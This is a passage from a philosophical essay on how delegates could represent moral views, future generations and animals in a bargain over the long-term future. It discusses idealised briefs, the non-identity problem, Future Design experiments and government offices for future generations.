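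Plant considers a similar possibility within one person, where the representative of the moral theory with the most credence could "overpower" the others. He expects this to be rare, because a weaker theory's representative has its own share of the person's future time and money. If the stronger representative forces it to accept a meat dinner today, it can refuse to cooperate when the stronger one wants something later. Hens and people born in 2300 lack this protection because they can't threaten to stop cooperating.

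For parties like these, the disagreement point has to be an entitlement that more powerful parties agree to respect. Kaczmarek and colleagues model the disagreement point on markets with well-defined property rights, but real markets have courts to enforce those rights. A trustee would have to hold the hens' share and spend it for them if the talks failed. The trustee would need to understand hens to spend it well, so the same misunderstanding that harmed the negotiations could also lead the trustee to spend the share badly.

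Using the worst available outcome as the hens' disagreement point avoids the need for a trust but gives them very little protection. If that outcome were the most crowded cages anyone could build, a slightly larger cage would count as a gain. The formula might still produce a better outcome for the hens, but it would no longer rule out a deal that kept them in cages.

People who may never exist create a different problem for the formula. Suppose that Ann will exist only under one plan and Ben only under another, that each life would be worth 10 to the person living it, and that neither will exist if the talks fail. If not existing counts as zero, each plan gives one of them a gain of 10 and the other a gain of 0, so the plans tie with a product of zero. Tossing a coin between the plans would give each of them an expected gain of 5, which yields the highest product. If every possible person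 had a delegate, any definite plan would score zero because it would leave somebody out.

Greaves points out a related fault. The formula gives almost no guidance if someone has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, because no outcome can count as a gain under that theory.

Some views also deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, and on those views Ann and Ben have no gains to multiply. A single delegate for everyone who will exist would avoid a separate zero for each person left out. But she would still have to decide whether creating more people counts as a gain for the party she represents. She couldn't ask its members, because the answer helps determine who they will be.

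## Whether to represent a moral view as held or as idealised

In the previous section, a delegate who misreported Far's values left it worse off than if the talks had failed. A delegate can avoid that mistake only if somebody knows her party's values. Two numbers were enough to describe the values of Near and Far, but people with real moral views get facts wrong, contradict themselves and leave a great deal undecided. Their delegate could represent the view they hold now, or the idealised view they would hold if they corrected their factual errors, removed the contradictions and thought it through properly.

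### Four possible briefs

A hypothetical movement called the Wardens wants to protect wild nature and has a claon a region with 1,000 planets. The Wardens say nobody should touch any of the planets, largely because they assume that most have native life. Their founder wrote a careful book about the value of living ecosystems but never mentioned lifeless rock. In fact, only 10 of the planets have life, and if the Wardens learned this, they would happily give up the other 990. If they then spent thousands of years thinking, they might decide that they had loved nature for the happiness of wild creatures, and want ecosystems without predators.

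| Brief | What the delegate works from | What she asks for |
|---|---|---|
| As-held | What adherents now say | All 1,000 planets left alone |
| Written | The best written statement of the view | Protection for living ecosystems, with no guidance about barren planets |
| Corrected | What adherents would accept after correcting facts and inconsistencies | The 10 living planets left alone, and the other 990 available for trade |
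| Reflective | What adherents would hold after long, open-ended reflection | An end to predators on the 10 living planets |

The choice of brief greatly affects the bargain. A delegate with the as-held brief would refuse to trade 990 barren planets for a permanent guard on the living ones, a deal any informed Warden would want. With the reflective brief, she would give up the wild ecosystems that people joined the movement to protect.

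### The argument for correcting a view

The case for an idealised brief goes like this:

1. Adherents make mistakes by their own standards.
2. They want to get rid of those mistakes.
3. Some procedure removes the mistakes and gives a determinate result.
4. So the delegate should speak for the corrected view.

Philosophers have long had a similar debate about what is good for a person. The simplest theory is that something is good for you if you want it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. People can also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Many philosophers therefore look to what a person would want if she were fully informed. This theory doesn't require anyone to be fully informed. Loeb (1995) points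 out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that we can still ask what would motivate a fully informed person, and that her good would still depend on something in herself.

But a fully informed version of you might be a very different person. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem is little guide to what would make the labourer's life go well. Peter Railton proposed treating the informed self as an adviser. He thought we should ask what she would want her actual self to want in the labourer's actual circumstances, not what she wants for herself.

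Shemmer replies that the adviser then needs some standard for turning her own desires into advice. She might not wish her actual self well. We can't stipulate that she is benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's wellbeing, and wellbeing is what the theory was supposed to define. A delegate with a reflective brief has a similar problem. Even if she knew what the Wardens would want after thousands of years of thought, she would still have to work out what those future Wardens would recommend for the present ones.

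The analogy with wellbeing is imperfect, since the Wardens don't think their own enjoyment is what makes forests matter. Still, the first premise is hard to deny for moral views too. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two people can disagree about legalising euthanasia purely because they expect different consequences. At least one of them has made a factual mistake, as the Wardens have about native life.

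### How much correction do adherents want?

The second premise is less secure. A Warden would probably feel helped if you told her that a planet was barren. She might not feel helped by an argument that would gradually convince her that forests don't matter, even though both would change what she asks for.

Some people see open-ended reflection as dangerous. A believer may think that losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her, and so avoid clever arguments against it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might accept only reflection that cannot lead them away from certain starting beliefs, such as a religion, environmentalism or a special concern for biological humans. They compare this to the way politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong.

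People without a creed can also reject idealisation. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, you are buying your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance, and would spend the money differently. Few people would put the present back for that reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective self as "an undesirably alien creature". They cite no survey for this guess, but it seems reasonable.

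So the premise holds for errors that adherents would recognise as errors, but it doesn't follow that they want to adopt whatever view they might reach on reflection.

### Repairing a watch that can't be wrong

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks people's attitudes create value should want to correct those attitudes. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to replace your watch's flat battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so you would have no reason to replace it. Enoch thinks the same goes for desires. If they make things valuable, the natural theory uses the desires people actually have, which gives absurd results in cases like the doomed marriage. But if we use informed desires instead because they give better results, we seem to be relying on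 some independent idea of what the right results are.

Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the thing you would get. The woman wants a marriage that doesn't exist. He says informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", which gives them a claim to authority even if nobody knows beforehand what they will be. He compares this to a careful taste test, where the organisers can have people clear their palates between ice creams and vary the order of the flavours without knowing which flavour ought to win. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

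Sobel's answer seems right about the barren planets. When the Wardens ask for 1,000 untouched planets, they are picturing forests, but most of the planets they would get are bare rock. His answer supports the reflective brief much less, because a thousand years of argument could change what the Wardens want without making their picture of a planet any more accurate. Someone who believes in independent moral facts, and thinks reflection tends to uncover them, does have a reason to continue the reflection. But then the delegate is looking for the moral truth, and it no longer matters much that she started with the Wardens.

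### Does reflection lead to one place?

The third premise is that some procedure gives a determinate result. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against expecting one, at least if there are no independent moral facts. They compare reflection to people setting off on foot from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even small differences in direction will have taken them far apart.

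They call the choices that lead people to different conclusions "free parameters". Some concern ethics itself, such as how to trade one good against another. Others concern the procedure for reflecting, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far from the starting point reflection may go.

For example, suppose the Wardens believe that people should leave wild ecosystems alone, and also that people should prevent terrible suffering when they can do so cheaply. They then learn that a cheap technology could stop predators from killing, so the two rules conflict. They can remove the contradiction by making an exception to either rule. Both options are consistent and fit all the facts, but the two resulting delegates would ask for opposite things on the 10 living planets.

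The Wardens could choose the procedure themselves, but they may disagree about that too. If we instead ask which procedure they would choose after reflection, we need a procedure for that reflection, and the same problem arises for that procedure.

Two philosophers doubt that the ideal adviser is possible. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains her objection with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, you have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

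In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable. One of his examples is an adviser who has to compare all the first kisses a person might have. After a few, she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. She could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, but then, as the LessWrong discussion *Against utilitarianism* sets out, her judgements at different times might contradict each other, and it is unclear how to combine them.

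Norlin replies that Rosati never quite shows the adviser to be impossible, and that her objections apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. They would not apply to an adviser who knew only as much as the actual person could come to know. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests accepting some indeterminacy. If some well-informed versions of you recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for you.

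A delegate could treat rival corrections in the same way, accepting a deal only if it improved on the disagreement point under every reasonable correction of the view. The Wardens' delegate could still trade away the barren planets, since both corrections allow it, but she couldn't agree to anything about predators. She would miss some good deals, but the movement's position wouldn't depend on one person's opinion about how to make its view consistent.

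### A delegate whom everyone would disown

Suppose the Wardens' delegate demands an end to predators, and every Warden says that she doesn't speak for them. Her authority comes from imaginary Wardens who have thought for thousands of years, and the real ones might reasonably say that she represents those imaginary Wardens instead. On this argument, a delegate whom every adherent would disown doesn't represent them, however carefully someone prepared her brief.

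Murphy (1999) notes the parallel with an old complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people agree on principles for a society. Critics such as Ronald Dworkin asked why such an agreement should bind real people. Murphy also quotes Sobel's point that the limitations we remove from an ideal adviser help shape what we can value. Perhaps the Wardens love old forests partly because the forests outlive them and nobody could rebuild one. An adviser who lived for a million years and could rebuild anything might not love them.

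In Rosati's version of the argument, a person's good has to connect with something she cares about, and she may not care what her ideal adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

One reply is that people often do care. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues against Rosati that our ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of our motivation. A Warden who wants a wiser version of herself to guide her has, in a sense, approved the delegate in advance. But this reply works only for people who have such an ideal, and the believer who avoids clever arguments does not have one.

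Another reply is that people can disown a delegate because they still make the mistake she has corrected. The Wardens might be furious with someone who gave up 990 planets, until they saw the survey. Sobel similarly points out that visitors who ask local people where to eat don't feel that the locals are imposing alien tastes on them, even though the advice depends on knowledge the visitors lack.

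Shemmer offers a useful way to tell the cases apart. An adviser should be able to justify her advice to the person she advises, or at least to somebody that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise, he says, it "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". The delegate who gave up the barren planets could justify that choice to any astronomer among the Wardens. The delegate who wanted to abolish predators would be imposing on the Wardens if she relied on reasoning that neither they nor anybody they trusted could follow. The authorisation argument is therefore strong against most reflective briefs but weak against modest corrections.

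It also matters why the view has a seat. If the Wardens have one because a million people are Wardens, those people are the party to the bargain, and their unanimous objection counts heavily. If a theory has a seat because it might be true, nobody has the same standing to disown its delegate.

### A creed, a kind of hedonism and a split church

A religious community might want to fill its galaxy with monasteries. If its delegate concludes that most members would stop believing after enough study, she might trade the monasteries for things they would want as unbelievers. Shemmer discusses the reverse case, in which someone's fully informed self has a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. He thinks this gives the actual person no good reason to convert. If he is right, the members have no good reason to give up their faith just because their informed selves would,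 when the evidence permits them to keep it.

The case is harder if the evidence does refute the creed, but changing the brief still seems wrong. When seats depend on credence, people who accept the evidence will lower their credence and the creed will lose seats, just as Kira would take delegates from a theory after hearing a good argument against it. If the remaining delegates also gave up the creed, the evidence would count twice and nobody would speak for the creed. When seats depend on membership, members who lose their faith can leave and take their share of the seats with them.

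The delegate can still correct mistakes within the creed, such as a belief that a planet has the water the community's rituals require when it has none. She could also insist that the contract let later generations put the galaxy to other uses. This would protect members who changed their minds without presuming that they will.

Suppose many people give some credence to a precise form of hedonism on which only the total amount of pleasure matters, but nobody fully holds it. There are no adherents to ask, so the delegate has to start from the written theory. The theory is clear enough for her to reject a deal that lowers total pleasure for nothing in return. But in a bargain over galaxies, nearly everything depends on what pleasure really is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even two people who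 agreed on classical utilitarianism could disagree about these details.

Suppose the delegate has 100 galaxies and thinks two readings of the theory are equally likely to be right. One favours simple minds in constant intense bliss, and the other favours long lives full of varied pleasures.

| Use of the 100 galaxies | Value if intensity is what counts | Value if variety is what counts | Average |
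|---|---|---|---|
| All for intense bliss | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| All for varied pleasures | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Half for each | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Lives that combine both fairly well | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Dividing the galaxies removes the risk of getting almost nothing, but it doesn't raise the average. Only the combined lives do that, and a delegate has a reason to look for them only if she admits that her brief is incomplete instead of quietly picking a version.

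Open-ended reflection would be a mistake here for a different reason. If the hedonist delegate reflected until she decided that knowledge and friendship matter too, she would be speaking for another theory, which may already have its own delegates. Hedonism would lose its representation, and the other theory would have more votes than people's credence in it warrants.

The third case is a movement that has split. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Mormon Church, which once endorsed polygamy as a defining practice. Under intense pressure from the US government, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890. Most Mormons today disapprove of it, though small breakaway groups still practise it.

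Suppose a bargain had begun soon after the Mormon church banned polygamy in 1890, with 70 per cent of members accepting the ban and 30 per cent rejecting it. A delegate who wanted to correct the church's view would have to decide what counted as an error. She might restore polygamy if she removed the effects of government pressure, but she would keep the ban if she accepted the church's teaching that its president can receive new revelations. An outsider has no neutral way to choose, because each side's answer depends on its own account of who has authority in the church.

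The fairest solution is probably to give each side its own delegate, with 70 and 30 per cent of the weight, rather than try to decide which side is orthodox. This is fairly safe under the weighted version of Nash's formula, because a view gains nothing by splitting into identical parts. The two delegates could still act together wherever the sides agree.

### Correcting a view one step at a time

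Adherents could keep control of the process by approving each correction. The delegate would start from the as-held brief and propose one change at a time, explaining each and adopting it only if they agreed. She would stop when they no longer wanted to consider changes. The Wardens might accept the survey of the barren planets, then a more careful definition of an ecosystem, and then refuse to discuss predators.

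This answers much of the authorisation argument, because real people have agreed to every change. It also lets a religious community rule out reflection on its creed from the start. However, some errors will survive. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people can be argued quickly into conclusions they would need ages of reflection to reach, and compare the attempt to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

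People could agree to each step without agreeing to the result. Suppose every step replaces 5 per cent of what remains of the original brief. After 20 steps, about 36 per cent of it is left (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and the people who approved the last step may no longer think like those who approved the first. The delegate could show the final brief to adherents who hadn't taken part and let them reject it. If they did, she could go back to the last version they accepted.

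The order of the steps can matter too. Wardens who first hear a moving account of how prey animals die might make an exception to their rule about leaving nature alone, and then find arguments for that rule unconvincing. If they had heard those arguments first, they might never have made the exception. A skilled speaker could exploit this. One safeguard would be to split the adherents into groups, give them the arguments in different orders, and adopt only the changes that every group accepted. Another would be to have the same speaker argue for the opposite change to a separate group. If the speaker persuaded both groups, that would mostly be evidence of the speaker's skill.

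### Would adherents recognise their own view?

All this assumes that the delegate began with an accurate account of what adherents believe. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check this, which he called the *ideological Turing test*. You pass if you can state an opponent's view so well that people can't tell you from someone who holds it.

To test an outsider's brief for the Wardens, organisers could show it to 100 Wardens alongside a brief by a fellow Warden and ask which is the outsider's. If the Wardens can't tell, about 50 will guess right, and the number will usually be between 40 and 60. A result of 75 would mean the outsider had got something wrong, even if nobody could say exactly what.

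A brief can pass this test and still distort a negotiation. Near placed 0.05 of all value on distant space, and a delegate who reported 0.20 halved what Far received. Near's adherents would recognise as theirs a brief that said only "we care mostly about our own region", but that statement fits both figures. The judges should therefore also see how the outsider would answer questions about particular deals, such as how much of distant space Near would give up for one more local star.

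A corrected brief should fail the test, since any Warden would notice that a typical member wouldn't offer up 990 planets. The test is more useful for checking the as-held brief. Adherents can then approve or refuse each departure from it. The test can also reveal a split among adherents. If half the members of a church call a statement of their faith perfect and the other half call it heresy, one delegate probably can't speak for both.

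If nobody fully holds a theory, its judges would have to be people with some credence in it. They could recognise a caricature of hedonism, for example, but they might also prefer a softened version in which friendship and knowledge also matter a little, because it is closer to what they believe.

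## Future people: who they are and what can be claimed for them

Unlike the Wardens, people born in 2300 can't read their delegate's brief and complain about it. Their delegate also faces another difficulty, because the deal she makes will help decide who they are.

### Why the client keeps changing

Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, probably nobody then alive would have existed under a different policy.

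In Parfit's Depletion case, a community can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse after that, which seems clearly wrong. But the people living in the worse period can't complain that the policy harmed them, provided their lives are worth living, because they would never have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that this conflicts with the common intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Conserving very probably benefits no particular future people. According to the Encyclopedia, it brings a different and better-off group into existence.

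The non-identity problem makes it hard for a delegate to fail. Suppose the parties are choosing between three plans for settling a region, and no one would exist under more than one of them. Each life gets a score for how well it goes, and any life that scores above zero is worth living.

| Plan | People in 2300 | Wellbeing of each | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 billion | 4 | 40 billion |
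| Slow | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion |
| Crowded | 100 billion | 2 | 200 billion |

If the delegate lazily agrees to Fast, the 10 billion people it creates can't say that she made them worse off, and neither could the people of Crowded. A delegate whose only duty was to avoid harming her clients could accept almost any plan, so her brief must include more than that duty.

### Three possible briefs

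The organisers could tell her to serve whoever will live there. She would then treat her client as a position that somebody will fill, much as an architect designs a school for pupils who haven't enrolled. A better building may attract different children, but the architect should still design it well for whoever comes. With this brief, she should prefer Slow to Fast, because whoever lives in the region will have a better life. She still couldn't choose between Slow and Crowded, because the average life is better in Slow, the total is higher in Crowded, and the brief doesn't specify which matters.

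Another approach is to give a seat to everyone who might exist. There are 120 billion possible people, and the 100 billion in Crowded would hold 83 per cent of the seats. If they all voted for the plan that would create them, Crowded would win, even if each of its lives scored only 0.1. Its total would then be 10 billion, the lowest of the three. Nearly everyone, including total utilitarians, would object to that result.

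So a decision about seats would also settle a dispute in population ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theories avoid the non-identity problem but imply the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Philosophers usually count this as a serious objection to a theory. The organisers would reach a worse conclusion just by deciding on seats, before anyone had made an argument.

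They could try to repair the rule by giving each plan one seat, but then anybody could add seats by proposing ten slightly different versions of Fast. They could also weight each possible person by the probability that she will exist, but that probability depends on how the vote goes. Total utilitarianism already has delegates who will argue for creating more happy people, so seats for possible people would count much the same concern twice, as happened when both the hens and Victoria voted for the hens' welfare.

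The last approach is to represent only general interests that almost anyone would have, such as freedom from misery and the ability to choose how to live. The delegate could demand that nobody's life score below 3, which would rule out Crowded, and that the inhabitants have the power to revise the contract. She would need to know very little about them. But Fast and Slow both meet her demands, so she would have no reason to insist on Slow. An empty region would also satisfy a ban on misery.

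Leaving future people room to choose also reduces what their delegate can obtain for them. A party that would give up a galaxy in return for a permanent promise will offer less if people in 2300 can cancel the promise. The delegate would have to decide how much future wealth to sacrifice for future freedom, and her clients might not agree with her decision.

A sensible brief would probably combine two of these approaches. The delegate would insist on the general interests as a minimum, then seek the best lives for whoever will exist. She would leave how many people to create to the delegates of the moral theories that disagree about it. These questions won't separate fully, because real plans will rarely have equal populations, but this approach avoids settling population ethics by counting the votes of people who may never exist.

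### Proposals for giving them a voice

In *Political Representation for Future Generations* (1983), Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren made an early case for representing the unborn. They thought it was enough that future people will have interests somebody can act on now. On this view, people can have a representative without choosing one, just as a baby has a guardian it didn't choose.

In *Representative Democracy and the Environment* (1996), Andrew Dobson proposed a proxy electorate, a group of living people who would vote for representatives on behalf of future generations. He suggested the sustainability lobby for this role, since its members already care about the condition in which we leave the planet. This resembles Mansbridge's advice to select representatives who already want the right things.

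It also assumes that environmentalists want what future people will want. That may be true of a stable climate, which people will need for almost any way of life. But the Wardens, who clearly belong to the sustainability lobby, would keep 990 barren planets empty, and the people of 2300 might prefer to live on them. The organisers would also need a test for membership of the lobby, and people with other aims would have a reason to join if membership gave them an extra vote.

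In *Giving a Voice to Posterity* (2005), Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future people, though he acknowledged that the idea faced serious problems of representation. *Constitutional Experiments* (2009) describes his alternative, which needs no special representatives. If at least a third of legislators thought a bill could seriously harm posterity, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum.

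Ekeli's later proposal mostly delays decisions. The final decision goes back to living voters, who may not care about posterity either. No election follows a bargain over galaxies, but the parties could copy the delay by letting a minority force a waiting period before a permanent clause took effect.

Dennis Thompson was more cautious about what anyone can claim for future people. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), he argued that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, protecting later citizens' ability to govern themselves. They wouldn't have to guess what those citizens would want. He suggested that governments publish posterity impact statements explaining any decision likely to reduce that ability.

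Thompson's trusteeship is a version of the brief about general interests that gives most weight to future people's freedom to choose. It gives a clear reason to resist contracts that bind forever. It helps less in choosing between two plans that leave people equally free but not equally well off.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill suggest posterity impact assessments, research bodies inside government to study long-term effects, and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate on behalf of future generations. They also discuss giving future generations their own legislative house. Random selection removes the need to win the next election, which Schmidt and Barrett describe in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) as a notorious source of short-sightedness, but it doesn't give the citizens any special knowledge of what people in 2300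 will need.

None of these proposals gives future people seats in proportion to their numbers. Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that 10¹⁴ people are still to come even if humanity never leaves Earth. That is about 10,000 for each person alive, so if everyone had an equal vote, the living would have about 0.01 per cent of the votes. If humanity might settle other stars, or if future minds might be digital, the estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating all such figures very cautiously.

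### Can anyone represent the unborn?

Anja Karnein, in *Can We Represent Future Generations?* (2016), doubts that any of this amounts to representation, because the unborn can neither appoint nor dismiss anyone. Someone who speaks for them can therefore gain power over living people while claiming almost anything on behalf of the unborn, who won't contradict her. For example, an opponent of nuclear power could say that future people want no nuclear waste, and a supporter could say that they want a cool planet.

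It is also unclear whether future people are entitled to a say at all. Schmidt and Barrett discuss two popular principles for deciding who belongs in a democracy. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. The non-identity problem makes this principle harder to apply to future people, because a decision may not affect your interests if you wouldn't have existed without it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision binds should have a say. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that we don't rule future people in this sense, because they can repeal our laws.

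Beckman's argument works reasonably well for ordinary laws, but someone born under one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's AI-enforced contracts couldn't repeal it. The harder an agreement is to escape, the stronger the case that the people it will bind should have a delegate when the parties write it.

The non-identity problem is also a weaker objection here than it first seems. Suppose a contract leads to a woman's birth in 2300 and forbids her to leave her planet. She may owe her existence to the contract, but the ban still restricts her once she exists. We don't usually think parents may treat their child however they like just because the child wouldn't exist without them.

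Karnein's objection is harder to answer. A parliament could appoint a delegate for the unborn, as a court appoints a guardian for a baby, and that would give the delegate a legal right to act. The public might even support this. Schmidt and Barrett cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most lawyers and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. But the delegate's authority would come from the living, and it wouldn't show that she understood the people she represented.

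One possible replacement for accountability is to tie the delegate's pension to the verdict of another assembly in thirty years. That assembly would know more about how her decisions turned out, and it would have some reason to be fair if it expected a later assembly to judge it in turn. But its members would still be closer to us than to the people of 2300, and a mistake that takes two centuries to show would not affect her pension.

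A sceptic could also drop the word "representation" and say only that the living must consider the interests of the unborn. This would describe more accurately where the delegate's authority comes from, but it wouldn't make her job easier, because somebody would still have to decide what to ask for.

### An imaginary future generation

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has studied what happens when living people take on this role. *Future Design* (Saijo 2019) describes his proposal to choose some members of the present generation to form a "Ministry of the Future" and negotiate with the rest. He was shocked to hear that the Iroquois had already made decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come. He calls his approach Future Design, and the Japanese town of Yahaba was the first place to put it into practice.

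Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested it on students at a Japanese university. They put the students in groups of three and arranged the groups in chains, with each group playing one generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and agree on how to share the money. In the first generation, Option A paid the group 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Option A reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while Option B left them unchanged. If five groups in a row chose B, they would earn 13,500 yen in total. If they all chose A, they would earn 9,000, and the fifth group would get nothing.

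In some chains, one student in each group drew a card telling her to negotiate for the groups that would come later. Her pay still depended on her present group's earnings, so she lost money if she negotiated well for later groups.

| | Groups choosing the sustainable option |
|---|---|
| No delegate for later groups | 7 of 25 (28 per cent) |
| One delegate for later groups | 21 of 35 (60 per cent) |

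The delegates also seem to have influenced the other students. In groups with a delegate, 36 of the 67 other members whose final view the researchers could classify supported Option B, compared with 21 of 75 students in groups without one. The gain came from groups in which at least one member was not classed as prosocial, based on questions the students answered after the game about how they liked to divide money with others. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a delegate chose B, but none of the 9 without one did. When all three members were prosocial, about half of the groups chose B, with or without a delegate.

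The delegates were less faithful than these results might suggest. Of the 33 whose final position the researchers could classify, 23 supported Option B and 10, almost a third, supported Option A, which took money from the people they were supposed to represent. They had been in the role for at most ten minutes, and loyalty cost about 300 yen each.

Kamijo and colleagues point out that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The students could also see later participants in the waiting room, and one person in a group of three has a large share of the discussion. The 60 groups came from only 12 chains, and each group knew what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the groups weren't fully independent.

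The bigger limitation for a bargain over the future is that the delegates represented real people who would exist whatever the group chose, and who obviously preferred more yen. The experiment shows that a delegate can make a group more generous to people whose interests everyone understands, but not whether she would have understood people whose interests were unclear.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a one-player version. The player first imagined being in the next generation and made requests of the present one, then returned to her own position and chose. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these players were 15.8 per cent more likely to choose sustainably. The 2026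 paper also describes a study in Bangladesh in which an imaginary future generation changed decisions in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another study in which the exercise did not increase people's willingness to donate to environmental groups.

Their own experiment involved 950 people in Taiwan. About half imagined travelling to 2050 in a time machine and wrote down what they found there. Back in the present, they acted as representatives of future generations and compared carbon tax schemes with a plan that had no carbon tax. They were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the tax, depending on the scheme. But just before choosing, they also read a reminder that present emissions affect the future climate, which made it fairly clear what a representative ought to choose. Everyone received the same voucher whatever they chose, so choosing the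 tax cost them no money.

Reading a letter from a future person may influence people less than speaking on behalf of future people. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents one of three kinds of text about the climate in 2050: a factual report, an AI-written letter from a stranger living then, or an AI-written letter from their own child as an adult. The main analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read about both a good and a bad future. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies. Donations were 3 or 4 percentage points higher after a letter, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Letters from the parents' own children worked no better than letters from strangers.

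The difference may arise because these parents only had to read, while the Japanese delegates had to argue a case in front of other people, though the studies also differ in country, subject and much else. A language model wrote the letters from a climate model's projections, so a parent who was moved by her child's letter still hadn't learned anything about what her child would actually want.

Proxies may also be less generous to future people who seem unlike them. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies using a game like Kamijo's, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People were more likely to choose sustainably when future members of their own group would benefit, and more likely to choose selfishly when outsiders would. This happened both with groups invented for the experiment and with Japanese and Chinese nationality. The inhabitants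 of a distant galaxy might seem more foreign to their delegate than any group in these studies.

### Offices for future generations

A few governments have set up permanent offices to represent future people. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. He could demand information from government bodies, give opinions on bills, and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare his opinion. Some members came to think he had too much power to interfere in their work. The Knesset didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the office.

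Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, mostly about the environment, and could press authorities and companies to stop harmful activities. The constitution that took effect in 2012 merged his office into that of a general ombudsman. A deputy ombudsman still represents future generations, but with less independent power.

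Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under a 2015 law. Public bodies must work towards seven wellbeing goals, and the commissioner can review what they do and recommend changes. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, but the commissioner can't block its decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much difference she made.

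The Israeli and Hungarian offices had more power to obstruct than the Welsh office, which mainly advises. Politicians removed or weakened those two, while the Welsh office has lasted. Three cases aren't enough to establish a rule, but they do show that any such office is vulnerable, because living politicians create it and can abolish it when it becomes inconvenient. In a bargain over the future, the parties would have to secure the delegate's position before the talks began, or the others could dismiss her as soon as she asked for a large concession.

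These offices also spent much of their effort on the environment, where future people's general interests are easiest to identify. We can say that a child born in 2100 would prefer clean water without knowing much about her. Such general interests would help much less in choosing between Slow and Crowded.

Governments at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it commits them in general terms to take future generations into account, and it takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy for them. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in an advisory opinion on climate change that fairness between generations should guide how states interpret their legal obligations. Neither the declaration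 nor the opinion gave future people a vote or gave anyone the power to delay a decision on their behalf. The General Assembly plans to review the declaration in the session that begins in 2028.

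## Animals: inferring interests and voting on their behalf

A delegate for animals has an advantage over a delegate for people born in 2300 because she can offer animals things and watch what they do. But she may still be wrong about whether a creature has interests, what those interests are, or how much they should count against the interests of others.

### Which animals have interests

A being is sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad to it, as pleasure and pain do. If a being feels nothing, it is hard to see how anything could go badly from its own point of view.

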